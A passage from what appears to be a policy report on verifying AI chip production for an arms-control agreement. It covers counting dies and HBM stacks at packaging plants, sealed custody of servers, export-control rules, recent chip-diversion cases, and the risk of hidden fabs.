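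Because the dies are mounted face down, a camera above the line can record their number, size and arrangement without capturing their circuits. Two large rectangles flanked by eight small ones are easy to recognise as an AI chip. Even a plant that makes a million packages a year assembles only about two a minute on average, so the camera could record all of them. Once the lid is on, an inspector would need an X-ray image or the plant's records to get the same information.

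The finished package is also the first object that can carry a single number for the whole chip. The plant can engrave this number on the lid, and the monitor can link it to the earlier camera picture.

More than one company may handle a package before it is finished. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, reported that TSMC had certified two outside firms, ASE and SPIL, for the final stage of CoWoS assembly, in which the module is attached to its substrate. When an outside firm does this stage, a monitor would have to count modules as they leave TSMC and again as they arrive at the other firm. The monitor could also compare the two companies' records of the hand-over, as with wafers that leave a fab. Matching records from ASE and SPIL would be weaker evidence, since ASE owns SPIL.

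### The scarcest part sets the limit

A plant can't finish more chips than its parts allow. If it used *L* logic dies, *H* HBM stacks and *I* interposers, and each chip needs *l* dies, *h* stacks and one interposer, the number of finished chips *N* has a ceiling:

N ≤ min(L/l, H/h, I)

The amounts used come from an account for each part, kept in the same way as a nuclear plant's.

Suppose a plant makes only chips like the B200 and uses 210,000 logic dies, 840,000 memory stacks and 104,000 interposers in a year. The dies and the stacks are each enough for 105,000 chips, but the interposers limit output to 104,000. If the plant reported 110,000 finished chips, some parts must have come from an unrecorded source.

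A cheat is more likely to report too few chips than too many, so the inspector also needs to know how many chips the parts should have yielded, which depends on losses. If, for illustration, 3% of modules fail during assembly on the interposer and 2% of the rest fail on the substrate or in the final test, the 104,000 modules fall to 100,880 after the first stage and leave about 98,900 working chips after the second. The remaining 2,000 dies and 8,000 stacks broke or failed before assembly.

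If the plant declares 90,000 chips, about 8,900 are missing. If it declares 98,000, the missing 900 are less than 1% of the modules, and an inspector who knows only the usual loss rates can't tell whether anything is wrong.

The inspector can avoid arguing about loss rates by asking to see the failed modules. About 5,100 would fail in a year, each with its two dies and eight stacks still attached. That is about 100 a week, few enough for a small team to look at every one. At the fab, more than half of the large dies on a wafer may be scrap. This difference is the best argument for making the main count at the packaging plant, though a plant that is new to the work may lose a much larger share of its modules.

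An inspector can also check a reported loss against the parts left over, which depend on when the loss occurred. When a module fails, the dies, memory and interposer are lost together, but when a die breaks before assembly, the memory intended for it stays in the store. If the plant writes off 20,000 dies as broken on arrival, it should have 80,000 stacks left over. If those stacks are missing too, they and the dies may be in 10,000 undeclared chips. The inspector would have to count the stacks, because a shelf could hold all of them and still look nearly empty. Each stack is roughly 11 mm along each side and less than a millimetre thick, so 80,000 of them would take up less than ten litres without their trays.

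Some false declarations pass this comparison easily:

| What the plant does | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Declares more chips than its parts allow | Parts came from an undeclared source |
| Writes off the dies of finished chips as broken before assembly | Memory stacks and interposers are missing too |
| Omits chips and all the parts in them from its books | Nothing, because the ratios stay correct |
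| Records working chips as failed modules | Nothing, unless someone examines the failures |
| Makes twice as many chips, each with one die and four stacks | Dies and stacks still match, but the plant uses twice as many interposers |
| Makes AI chips without HBM | The memory count is no help, but the die count still is |

Leaving out chips and their parts together is the most serious of these. To hide 1,000 chips, the plant would omit 2,000 dies, 8,000 HBM stacks and 1,000 interposers, and its remaining figures would still agree. Only the suppliers' shipping records, or the monitor's own counts at the door and over the production line, could reveal the omission. TSMC often makes the logic dies and interposers and also packages them, so those figures may all come from one company. The memory comes from a different company, so the HBM maker's record is probably the most useful one for an inspector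 to get in Nvidia's supply chain.

The inspector also has to check the number of memory stacks per chip. Nvidia's H100 package has six positions for memory, but the common 80-gigabyte version uses five, while the later H200 uses the same kind of logic die with all six. If a plant declared 100,000 chips with six stacks each but fitted only five, it would have 100,000 stacks left over, enough for another 20,000 chips. It would still need 20,000 more logic dies, so the inspector should count all the parts even when one seems to be the bottleneck. The overhead camera would catch the missing stacks directly if it could tell a real stack from a blank piece of silicon in the sixth position.

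Counting HBM can't reveal AI chips that don't use it. Cerebras, an American company, sells an AI processor the size of a whole wafer that keeps its working memory on the same silicon and doesn't go through a CoWoS line. An agreement that defined AI chips by their HBM would leave such products out and encourage designers to make more of them.

### Rejects, lower grades and parts in storage

A module that fails the test has missed the designer's specification, but it may still be usable. If one of its eight memory stacks is dead, the other seven may work, and a buyer who can't get better chips might still want it. A packaging plant is therefore a practical place to apply the rule, from the draft by Scher and colleagues, that defective chips count as working until destroyed. Each failed module would keep its number and go into a sealed container, and inspectors would watch the plant crush the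 contents every week or two. If the plant wanted to study some failures first to improve its process, it could sign them out.

Many chips that pass the test are also partly defective. The full H100 design has 144 processing units, but the main server version uses only 132, and a version on a plug-in card uses 114. A correct count of chips can therefore give the wrong amount of computing power. If an agreement calculated H100-equivalents in proportion to the number of running units, a plant that declared 100,000 132-unit chips as the 114-unit version would report about 86,400 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000.

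Whether the disabled units can be turned back on depends on how the plant switched them off. Burning out tiny fuses on the die should be permanent, but somebody might later reverse a change to a software setting. An inspector could put a random sample of the lower-grade chips on a test machine and try to turn the missing units back on. If inspectors can't rule out reactivation, it is safer to count every chip at the highest grade its hardware might reach.

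A smaller problem is that plants can sometimes repair a package by replacing its lid or resoldering a module to its substrate, although they can rarely remove a die once the resin has set. A repaired package passes the counter twice, so the counter has to read its number to avoid counting it again, as with reworked wafers. The number also helps catch a plant that reports a package as scrap, then repairs and ships it, because the monitor would find the number on the scrap list but no matching module in the scrap container.

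Stored components deserve particular attention because packaging them takes weeks, while making a logic wafer can take months. Chip companies keep stocks of tested dies, often called die banks, in case demand rises or memory is late. A state with 200,000 suitable dies and 800,000 memory stacks in a warehouse could finish up to 100,000 chips like the B200 soon after leaving an agreement. This kind of breakout is a concern in the draft treaty, and a cap on finished AI chips wouldn't cover that stock. An annual cap would therefore need to limit stored parts as well, or count them as finished chips.

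Stored parts are easier to guard than parts on a production line. Nobody needs to handle them every day, so inspectors can count and photograph a tray, seal it, and then check the seal instead of recounting. The plant would report each time it broke a seal, and the number of parts taken out would have to match the number the camera over the line recorded soon afterwards. Interposers need the same checks, at least while they are scarce, because a plant that hides only one kind of part may be saving it to combine with parts it expects to get elsewhere.

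### Who can package AI chips

Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS with comparable scale or yield. TSMC's packaging plants are therefore the obvious places for a monitor to start, but AI chips could be made elsewhere too. According to Shilov, ASE and Amkor, the largest independent packaging companies, and JCET in China have technologies that resemble TSMC's and use the same tools. Shilov reported in 2023 that TSMC couldn't keep up with demand for CoWoS and wanted such firms to expand, which would reduce the concentration that helps a monitor.

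TSMC and the three big HBM makers don't regularly publish how many AI packages or HBM stacks they can make each month. Outside figures come mostly from analysts, who estimate them from equipment orders and customers' plans. An agreement would have to get the numbers from the companies, and if they reported capacity in wafers, inspectors would also need to know how many modules fit on each wafer. For example, a packaging line that can process 10,000 interposer wafers a month, with 15 modules on each, could make 1.8 million packages a year. If the next product were so large that only seven modules fit, the same line could make only 840,000, although each chip would probably be faster.

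Similarly, the number of AI chips that a supply of memory dies can support depends on how many dies go in each stack. Ignoring losses, a maker with 9.6 million good dies could build 800,000 stacks of twelve dies, enough for 100,000 chips with eight stacks each. With eight dies per stack, it could build 1.2 million stacks, enough for 150,000 chips. An inspector who wants to use memory production as a ceiling on chip production has to count stacks or assume the shortest stack usable in an AI chip.

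For China, memory may be the tightest limit on AI chip production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added American export controls on HBM, which have restricted what foreign makers can sell to Chinese buyers since December 2024. CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary computer memory, has been working on its own HBM. If the controls hold, an inspectorate could count every Chinese-made stack to get a fairly good upper limit on the number of new Chinese AI chips that use HBM. It would also need to know how many foreign stacks Chinese companies had stored before the controls began, and whether any had arrived since, perhaps inside other products. Without a separate estimate of the stored stacks, it would have to rely on China's declaration.

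### Firms that vouch for chips

American export controls already require foundries and packaging firms to report what they make and for whom. The controls apply to plants abroad because those plants use American technology. They test some of the measurements that a production count would need, but they are not themselves a production count.

The central rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), which covers logic chips made on 14- and 16-nanometre or newer processes. When a foundry or packaging firm wants to export such a chip, the US government presumes that the chip is a controlled AI chip for a data centre, which may need a licence, unless the firm can show otherwise.

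A firm can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is on a list of approved companies or qualifies as "authorised", which depends mainly on where the designer is headquartered and whether it agrees to report. The foundry can also package the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging firm can make the same attestation. For packages without HBM, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

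The firm estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for all the dies in the package. For illustration, at a density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the 30 billion limit corresponds to 300 mm² of die area. A 100 mm² phone chip would count as 10 billion transistors and pass, while the H100's 814 mm² die would count as about 81 billion.

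Adding up the dies in a package catches designers who split a processor to stay under a size limit at the fab. Two 160 mm² dies would count as only 16 billion transistors each, but as 32 billion together in one package. Nobody can calculate the total without knowing what goes into the package, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for the rule. A customer could order a die just below the old warning level of 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into something much faster.

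The bureau also said it didn't ask foundries to work out a chip's performance because a contract may forbid them to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The foundry does know which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packaging firm. An international monitor would face the same secrecy, so it is encouraging that an existing rule relies on die area, process and the presence of HBM. The camera view of a half-built package shows the die area and whether HBM is present, but not the process.

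The rule also requires foundries to report each quarter the names and quantities of the products they sold for each authorised designer. They don't have to report sales for approved designers, and the first list of 33 approved companies included Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so the reports leave out most of the world's AI chips. The exemption is reasonable for an export-control agency that wants to find suspicious newcomers, but a production monitor most needs counts for the large, trusted customers.

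All of this depends on companies reporting honestly and on officials being able to check. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the heaviest duties fall on the fabs, which have to verify what designers and packaging firms tell them. It also doubts that the bureau has the capacity to enforce the rule. One of its two authors used to be a lawyer at TSMC, so the complaint about burdens isn't impartial. The doubt about enforcement seems fair, since the bureau's own list had 24 approved packaging and testing firms, many with several plants.

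An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 limits when firms can rely on attestations. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that foundries and packaging firms can no longer use their own transistor attestations to clear a chip if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is located in certain countries, including China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The designer generally has to be approved or authorised. If it is neither, foundries and packaging firms now need a licence for controlled AI chips, whatever the destination.

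This will hurt some companies that aren't suspected of wrongdoing. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised because of where they are based, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

The American government has thus moved from judging chips by their technical properties towards judging them by who designed them, which it can do because it is free to turn customers away. An arms-control monitor would have to count the chips of a state it distrusts, made for designers it may know nothing about, so it would still need the die areas, the memory count and the finished packages.

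### The dies that reached Huawei

A case from October 2024 prompted much of this rule-making. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip. American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. An analysis by the think tank CSIS treats the episode as an example of how Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary designers to evade the controls.

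Published estimates of how many TSMC chips Huawei may have obtained differ. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million through front companies. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made almost 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's order and had probably ended up with Huawei.

These numbers may be consistent, since "more than 2 million" doesn't exclude almost three million, and Heim's figure covers everything TSMC made to that design, some of which may have been unusable or may never have arrived. Both totals probably refer to dies, because a foundry's "chip" is normally a bare die. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses one such die and its successor, the 910C, uses two. Two million dies could therefore become 2 million 910Bs or 1 million 910Cs, and three million dies could become 3 million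 or 1.5 million. If a figure of "2 million chips" doesn't specify dies or finished chips, it could misstate the number of finished AI chips by a factor of two.

The dies also needed memory. The 910C uses eight HBM stacks for its two dies, so at the same ratio 2 million dies require 8 million stacks and 3 million require 12 million. Any dies that Huawei couldn't match with memory would have stayed in storage. The number of dies is therefore an upper limit on the AI chips Huawei could make from this source, and an inspector would want to know how much HBM Huawei bought before treating it as an estimate.

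A monitor inside TSMC's fab would probably have counted these dies correctly. There was no secret production line, and nobody needed to hide wafers among the scrap. At 40 good dies per wafer, the 2 million dies would have come from 50,000 wafers, which left the fab in about 2,000 boxes as an ordinary order for a paying customer. The purchase records, mask logs and test results could all have agreed with each other and with the monitor's count, because the false entry was apparently the name of the company the dies were for.

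Matching the fab's shipments to packaging records would have exposed the dies that went to Huawei, but only if they were packaged at a plant outside the monitoring. Someone had to join those dies to HBM. If the agreement had required every large die to reappear in a numbered package at a declared plant, hundreds of thousands of dies would have shown up as missing long before TechInsights took one chip apart. If Huawei's supplier had used a monitored plant, the dies would have come out as properly numbered AI chips, and every figure at both factories would have been correct even though the chips belonged to the wrong customer.

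## Server assembly, sealed shipments and the hand-over to a register

An AI chip leaving the packaging plant is small enough to fit in a coat pocket. It can't run a program until contractors build it into a server, which gives it power, cooling and a network connection. Server assembly is a monitor's last chance to count chips inside a factory and the best time to record which data centre each one is going to.

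### From package to rack

Workers solder the package to a small circuit board that supplies its power. In a common type of server, they then fix eight of these boards to a larger one and put it in a metal case with two ordinary processors, memory and fans. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a whole cabinet, or rack, with 18 computing trays of four AI chips each. Cables connect the 72 chips so they can work as one machine. The contractor runs the finished server or rack under load, often for many hours, to find faults before packing it.

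Nvidia lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among its contractors. Quanta and Gigabyte in Taiwan and Dell and Super Micro in the United States also supply servers with Nvidia's chips. Assembly plants are in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and other countries, and in 2025 Nvidia announced new plants with Hon Hai and Wistron in Texas. Servers with Huawei's chips come mainly from Chinese plants.

Assembly is more dispersed than chipmaking because it doesn't need any machine as rare as an EUV scanner. The soldering lines resemble those that make boards for cars and televisions, and final assembly mostly needs floor space, trained staff, and enough electricity and cooling for the tests. If AI chips are on plug-in cards, a reseller can move them from one server to another with a screwdriver. Inspectors couldn't list every building where someone might assemble an AI server, but they could list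 the plants that receive new AI chips if the agreement let packaging plants ship only to declared assemblers.

Counting is fairly easy at those plants. A million chips a year would fill about 13,900 racks (38 a day) or 125,000 eight-chip servers (about 340 a day). An inspector can open a tray and see how many positions hold a chip, although the cooling plates hide the chips themselves. Weighing is a quick extra check. A GB300 rack weighs around 1.4 tonnes, so a scale with an error of 0.1% could be wrong by 1.4 kg. It would detect a missing computing tray, but not a single missing chip or a dummy tray of the right weight.

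### What an identifier proves

A printed serial number is the cheapest way to recognise a chip or server. Inspectors can read it with the power off, even on a dead chip. But someone can peel off a label or print a copy. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that in May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "Sandkyan". Federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment there the next day. A number engraved on the chip's lid is harder to remove, but someone can still copy it onto another lid.

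Chipmakers can also burn a number into the silicon by permanently changing tiny fuses, and software can read it while the chip is running. Moving a label doesn't change this number, and a substitute chip would have a different one. The remaining weakness is that whoever controls the server could make the software return the number of a chip in another country.

A cryptographic proof of identity is much harder to imitate. The chip holds a secret key that should never leave it, and the register holds a matching public key. The monitor sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the monitor checks the signature with the public key. An old reply doesn't work, because the number is different each time. To pass off another device as the chip, someone would need the secret key. The manufacturer could still put the same key into two chips, so the monitor would also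 have to watch the keys being installed.

A valid signature shows that the chip exists and works, but not where it is. An operator might forward the monitor's random number to a chip abroad and send back the real signature. The monitor can limit how far away that chip could be by timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 km away. Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai are roughly 3,700 km apart, so a round trip between them would take at least 37 milliseconds.

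Each millisecond of uncertainty about how long the chip takes to compute a signature adds 100 km to the possible distance. A slow network can also make a nearby chip look distant, so a late reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says Nvidia has developed software that estimates location partly from network delays.

A register would need each chip's fused number, engraved number and public key. The packaging plant could read the fused number during the final test and record it with the other two. Inspectors could then identify running chips by their signatures and dead chips by their engraved numbers.

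### From a sealed carton to a sealed rack

In a workable procedure, the packaging plant would seal each carton of chips and send the monitor a list of the identifiers engraved on the chips inside. When the carton reached the assembly plant, the monitor would check the seal, open the carton and photograph the identifiers. If they matched the list, the chips would move from the packaging plant's account to the assembler's. Under Shavit's chain of custody, the assembler would then be responsible for any that went missing.

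Manufacturers usually record which chip is on which board and which board is in which server, because they need this information for repairs. The register could use the same records. The long test before shipping is a convenient time to check them, since every chip is already running and can sign a random number. Chips that fail would go into a sealed container, and spares into a separate store.

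The monitor would then have to decide what to seal. A single seal on the crate would cost the least, but the customer would have to break it to install the rack. Seals on all 18 computing trays would remain useful after installation, but technicians would break one whenever they replaced a part. A crate seal is probably enough for the journey, with signatures replacing it once the rack has power.

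For each crate, the register would record the seal number, the 72 chip identifiers, the destination building, the recipient and a deadline for arrival. Without the deadline, a diverted rack would look just like one that customs had delayed. On arrival, someone who works for neither the seller nor the buyer would check the seal and request a signature from every chip. The recipient would take over responsibility only after these checks. The owner would have to go through the same steps before moving or reselling the rack.

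### One month's reconciliation

Suppose a plant builds only 72-chip racks. The following figures are invented:

| One month's account | Chips |
|---|---|
| In the plant at the start: 5,000 loose and 3,600 in 50 racks | 8,600 |
| Received from the packaging plant | +40,000 |
| Returned by customers for repair | +240 |
| Shipped in 540 racks | −38,880 |
| Shipped as spares | −400 |
| Sent back to the packaging plant as faulty | −310 |
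| Should be in the plant at the end | 9,250 |
| Found: 5,318 loose, 3,744 in 52 racks and 170 faulty | 9,232 |
| Missing | 18 |

The 18 missing chips are less than 0.04% of those the plant handled, but someone has to find them because chips, unlike nuclear powders, can be counted exactly. They also matter because each is faster than an H100, so together they would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

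The monitor can use the identifiers to work out which 18 chips to look for. Suppose 16 were in four replacement trays that staff sent to a customer without recording the shipment. The customer can start the trays, and the chips' signatures will confirm that they are the missing 16. Staff say the other two broke and were thrown away. If defective chips count as working until someone witnesses their destruction, those two stay on the plant's account.

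The monitor would need to compare identifiers even if the totals had matched, because somebody could have taken working chips from the store and replaced them with dead ones from the 240 returns.

The racks outside the plant may be a larger problem. Suppose that of the 540 racks shipped, 455 have arrived, 82 are still on the way and three are overdue. Those three contain 216 chips, 12 times as many as were missing inside the plant.

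### Where custody has failed

Evasion of American export controls shows what can happen to servers after they leave the factory. The controls restrict where servers can go, not how many can be made, and the people evading them are mostly traders trying to make money. A government that wanted to break an agreement would have more resources, so these cases probably understate how hard it is to keep track of servers.

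In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself. Many came from an American assembly plant and travelled through Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

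The alleged diversions included about $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, that would be 1,700 servers with 13,600 chips, more than a 10-megawatt data centre holds.

The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy auditors. The manufacturer's compliance staff audited one warehouse in August 2025. Some of these replicas were later used for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates that inspection to December. Before it took place, surveillance cameras filmed two men using a hair dryer to remove and attach serial-number stickers.

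One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

A count at the assembly plant would have been correct, and every sticker might have matched the sales records, but trying to start a dummy would have exposed it. Even if only one server in ten had been a dummy, inspectors who tried to start 22 at random would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one. Starting an air-cooled server takes little more than a strong power supply. A liquid-cooled rack can't run in an ordinary warehouse, so inspectors would have to rely on the seal until someone installed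 the rack.

In another case, serial numbers helped to trace a rack that had reportedly reached China. Bloomberg, which had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents, reported on November 27, 2026 that a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. Three days later, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Gigabyte said the numbers matched equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but that it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

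The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, which had shipped the rack as a sample, said it had the required export permits and a written promise from the customer not to divert it. Malaysia's government admitted that it had no specific law against re-exporting the chips. The serial numbers led to the last known buyer within days, but this happened about a year after delivery, and only because journalists had obtained the documents. A register with an arrival check would have flagged the rack within weeks if it never reached its declared site. If the buyer had moved it to Shanghai after that check, only later checks could have revealed the move.

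Destination records are also only as reliable as the person who fills them in. A Texas businessman pleaded guilty to smuggling after he shipped restricted Nvidia chips to Singapore, listed as "computer servers" in the paperwork, and then sent them on to Hong Kong, according to Covering Katy News.

In August 2025, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought might go to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others inside the servers. A tracker in the packaging stops being useful when someone throws the box away, and smugglers had already learned to look for trackers. Under an agreement, trackers could be openly attached to the seals on every crate. Smugglers could still remove them, but a missing or silent tracker would itself be a sign of possible tampering.

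A seller's checks depend on the buyer giving it access. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2026 that the company had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware. A month later, he told a Senate committee that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some inspections of shipments were blocked, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. These statements could both be true if Nvidia counted every installed chip but could not inspect some shipments. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips. He conceded that some of Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally, through "our customers' customers' customer".

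### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The software can check whether a chip is genuine, where it is and whether it is working. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions it has sold for data centres.

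The customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Nvidia says the program can't change the server's settings and that its code is public so customers can see what it collects. On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the program also gathers a signed record of the chip's configuration, which another Nvidia service compares with the expected values. These checks run daily or on demand. The program can also monitor older H100s and H200s, but without the signed record.

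Published accounts differ on who can see the results. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* says that Nvidia will be able to verify identities and locations during US government inspections. But Korea JoongAng Daily quotes the news site TechCrunch as saying that the software "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and can't identify smuggled chips on its own. Nvidia runs the service that receives the readings, so the disagreement may be about who has permission to look at them.

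Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The company also plans to keep visiting customers' sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that when Nvidia first described the software, it said the software couldn't switch chips off remotely, so the chips would keep running even after a confirmed diversion.

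The software can confirm a chip's location if the operator cooperates, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. A missing reading is suspicious only if someone knows that the chip exists and should be reporting. A register could provide that information if it started with identifiers from the packaging plant and set a deadline for each chip's first signature.

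## Hidden factories, existing stocks and chips outside the rules

Even if monitors correctly counted every AI chip made at every declared factory, a country could have more chips than its register listed. Some might have been made at an undeclared factory or before the agreement, and others might fall outside the agreement's definition of an AI chip. An accurate register also wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

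### Iraq before 1991 and the 9M729

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that a clean record at declared sites can prove little. In the 1980s, the IAEA visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the uranium Iraq had declared there. It found none missing, even at its last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in buildings at the same centre that inspectors did not routinely enter. Iraq was also building plants elsewhere to enrich uranium with large electromagnets.

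Outsiders learned the size of the programme only after Iraq lost the war. An Iraqi defector described the electromagnets, and in June 1991 inspectors filmed trucks carrying them away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. According to Baker, Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen the inspection system. States that accept the stronger version also declare certain non-nuclear buildings, such as those next to nuclear plants, and it is politically much easier for the IAEA to investigate a suspect site. The IAEA still relies on national intelligence agencies to volunteer tips about where to look.

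Intelligence also exposed Russia's 9M729, a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. American inspectors were still at Votkinsk when Russia began testing it in the late 2000s, but Votkinsk makes ballistic missiles, and another company developed the 9M729. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and shorter distances from a mobile one. From both sets of tests, American analysts recognised that it was a mobile missile with a banned range.

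The United States made its accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it, claimed a range below 500 kilometres and deployed the missile anyway. According to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025), Washington had told its allies about four battalions by 2019, and there may since have been a fifth. Intelligence had found the violation, but the United States could not publish most of its evidence, which made it easier for Russia to keep denying it. Russia would have found it harder to dispute a photograph taken at a factory gate by inspectors from both sides.

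### What China can make with older machines

Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could secretly build a fab for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Their argument is convincing for fabs that use EUV machines, but less so for fabs that make slower AI chips, which Chinese companies already produce without EUV.

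SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, called N+3, uses only DUV scanners. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The group doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a five-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor SMIC made on N+3 still found a significant efficiency gap, despite the chip's denser circuits. If AI chips made on this process have the same gap, a hidden data centre full of them would need more electricity for the same work, which would make it slightly easier to find.

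Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of an H100. Its 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia is likely to ship.

An inspectorate would have to keep updating its list of plants, because more companies are moving into advanced chipmaking. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than chip design. Reuters (2026) reports in *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* that China wants to raise its advanced output from less than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, to 100,000 within one to two years. SMIC, Hua Hong and several companies with links to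 Huawei are expanding such production or hope to start it.

### How small a hidden line could be

A state could secretly make AI chips in a known plant that officially makes only ordinary chips, rather than hide a whole fab. The secret work at Tuwaitha also took place inside a known site.

Suppose an undeclared production line processes 1,000 wafers a month to make chips like the Ascend 950, which uses two dies. Epoch AI gives the size of each die as about 400 mm², and the formula for dies per wafer gives 143 dies of that size. If only 30% of the dies work, the line could supply about 258,000 chips a year, ignoring packaging losses. If each chip counts as half an H100, a year's supply would equal about 129,000 H100s, or 15% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

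The line would need few scanners. At 34 DUV exposures per wafer, a year's production takes 408,000 exposures. One scanner running at 295 wafers an hour could complete them in about two months.

The other machines are more of an obstacle, and they need a clean room with very pure water and special gases. But research centres already run complete lines at low volume, so these requirements alone don't rule out a small secret line.

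Barnett and colleagues suggest watching for new fab construction. Satellites can do this well because a fab takes years to build and equip. But they would not reveal a new production line inside an existing fab, and electricity records would hardly reveal one either.

Tracking materials would help if few companies supplied them. Barnett and colleagues include silicon wafers among the inputs that governments could restrict, but Chinese companies make some of these wafers themselves. The hypothetical line would use 480 boxes of blank wafers a year, or about nine a week, while ordinary fabs buy the same wafers in huge numbers.

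HBM supply is also a weaker check on chip production than it seemed a few years ago. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 output, some 750,000 chips, will be a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses memory closer to the kind in phones than to HBM. This memory is slower, so Huawei sells the chip mainly for the part of running a model that depends least on memory speed. An inspector who estimated Huawei's production from its HBM supply would miss these chips.

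### Tracking the lithography machines

Lithography scanners are the best equipment to track, because a hidden line needs at least one to work and only a few companies make them. Inspectors could start with ASML's sales records and ask to see every machine on the list. If ASML had delivered 300 suitable scanners to a country and inspectors found 297, the owner would have to account for the other three. Orders for spare parts would be a second check, since scanners need regular maintenance.

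The list would have to include immersion DUV scanners as well as the rare EUV machines that most proposals mention, because the hypothetical line doesn't use EUV. Dutch records would not include machines from Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030, so tracking foreign scanners should work reasonably well until then. It would become less reliable after that, when an agreement signed now would be starting to mature.

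Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking such equipment would strengthen controls on fabs. They also expect secret fabs to become feasible as violations require less computing, though they think hidden data centres would still be harder to find.

### Tips and challenge inspections

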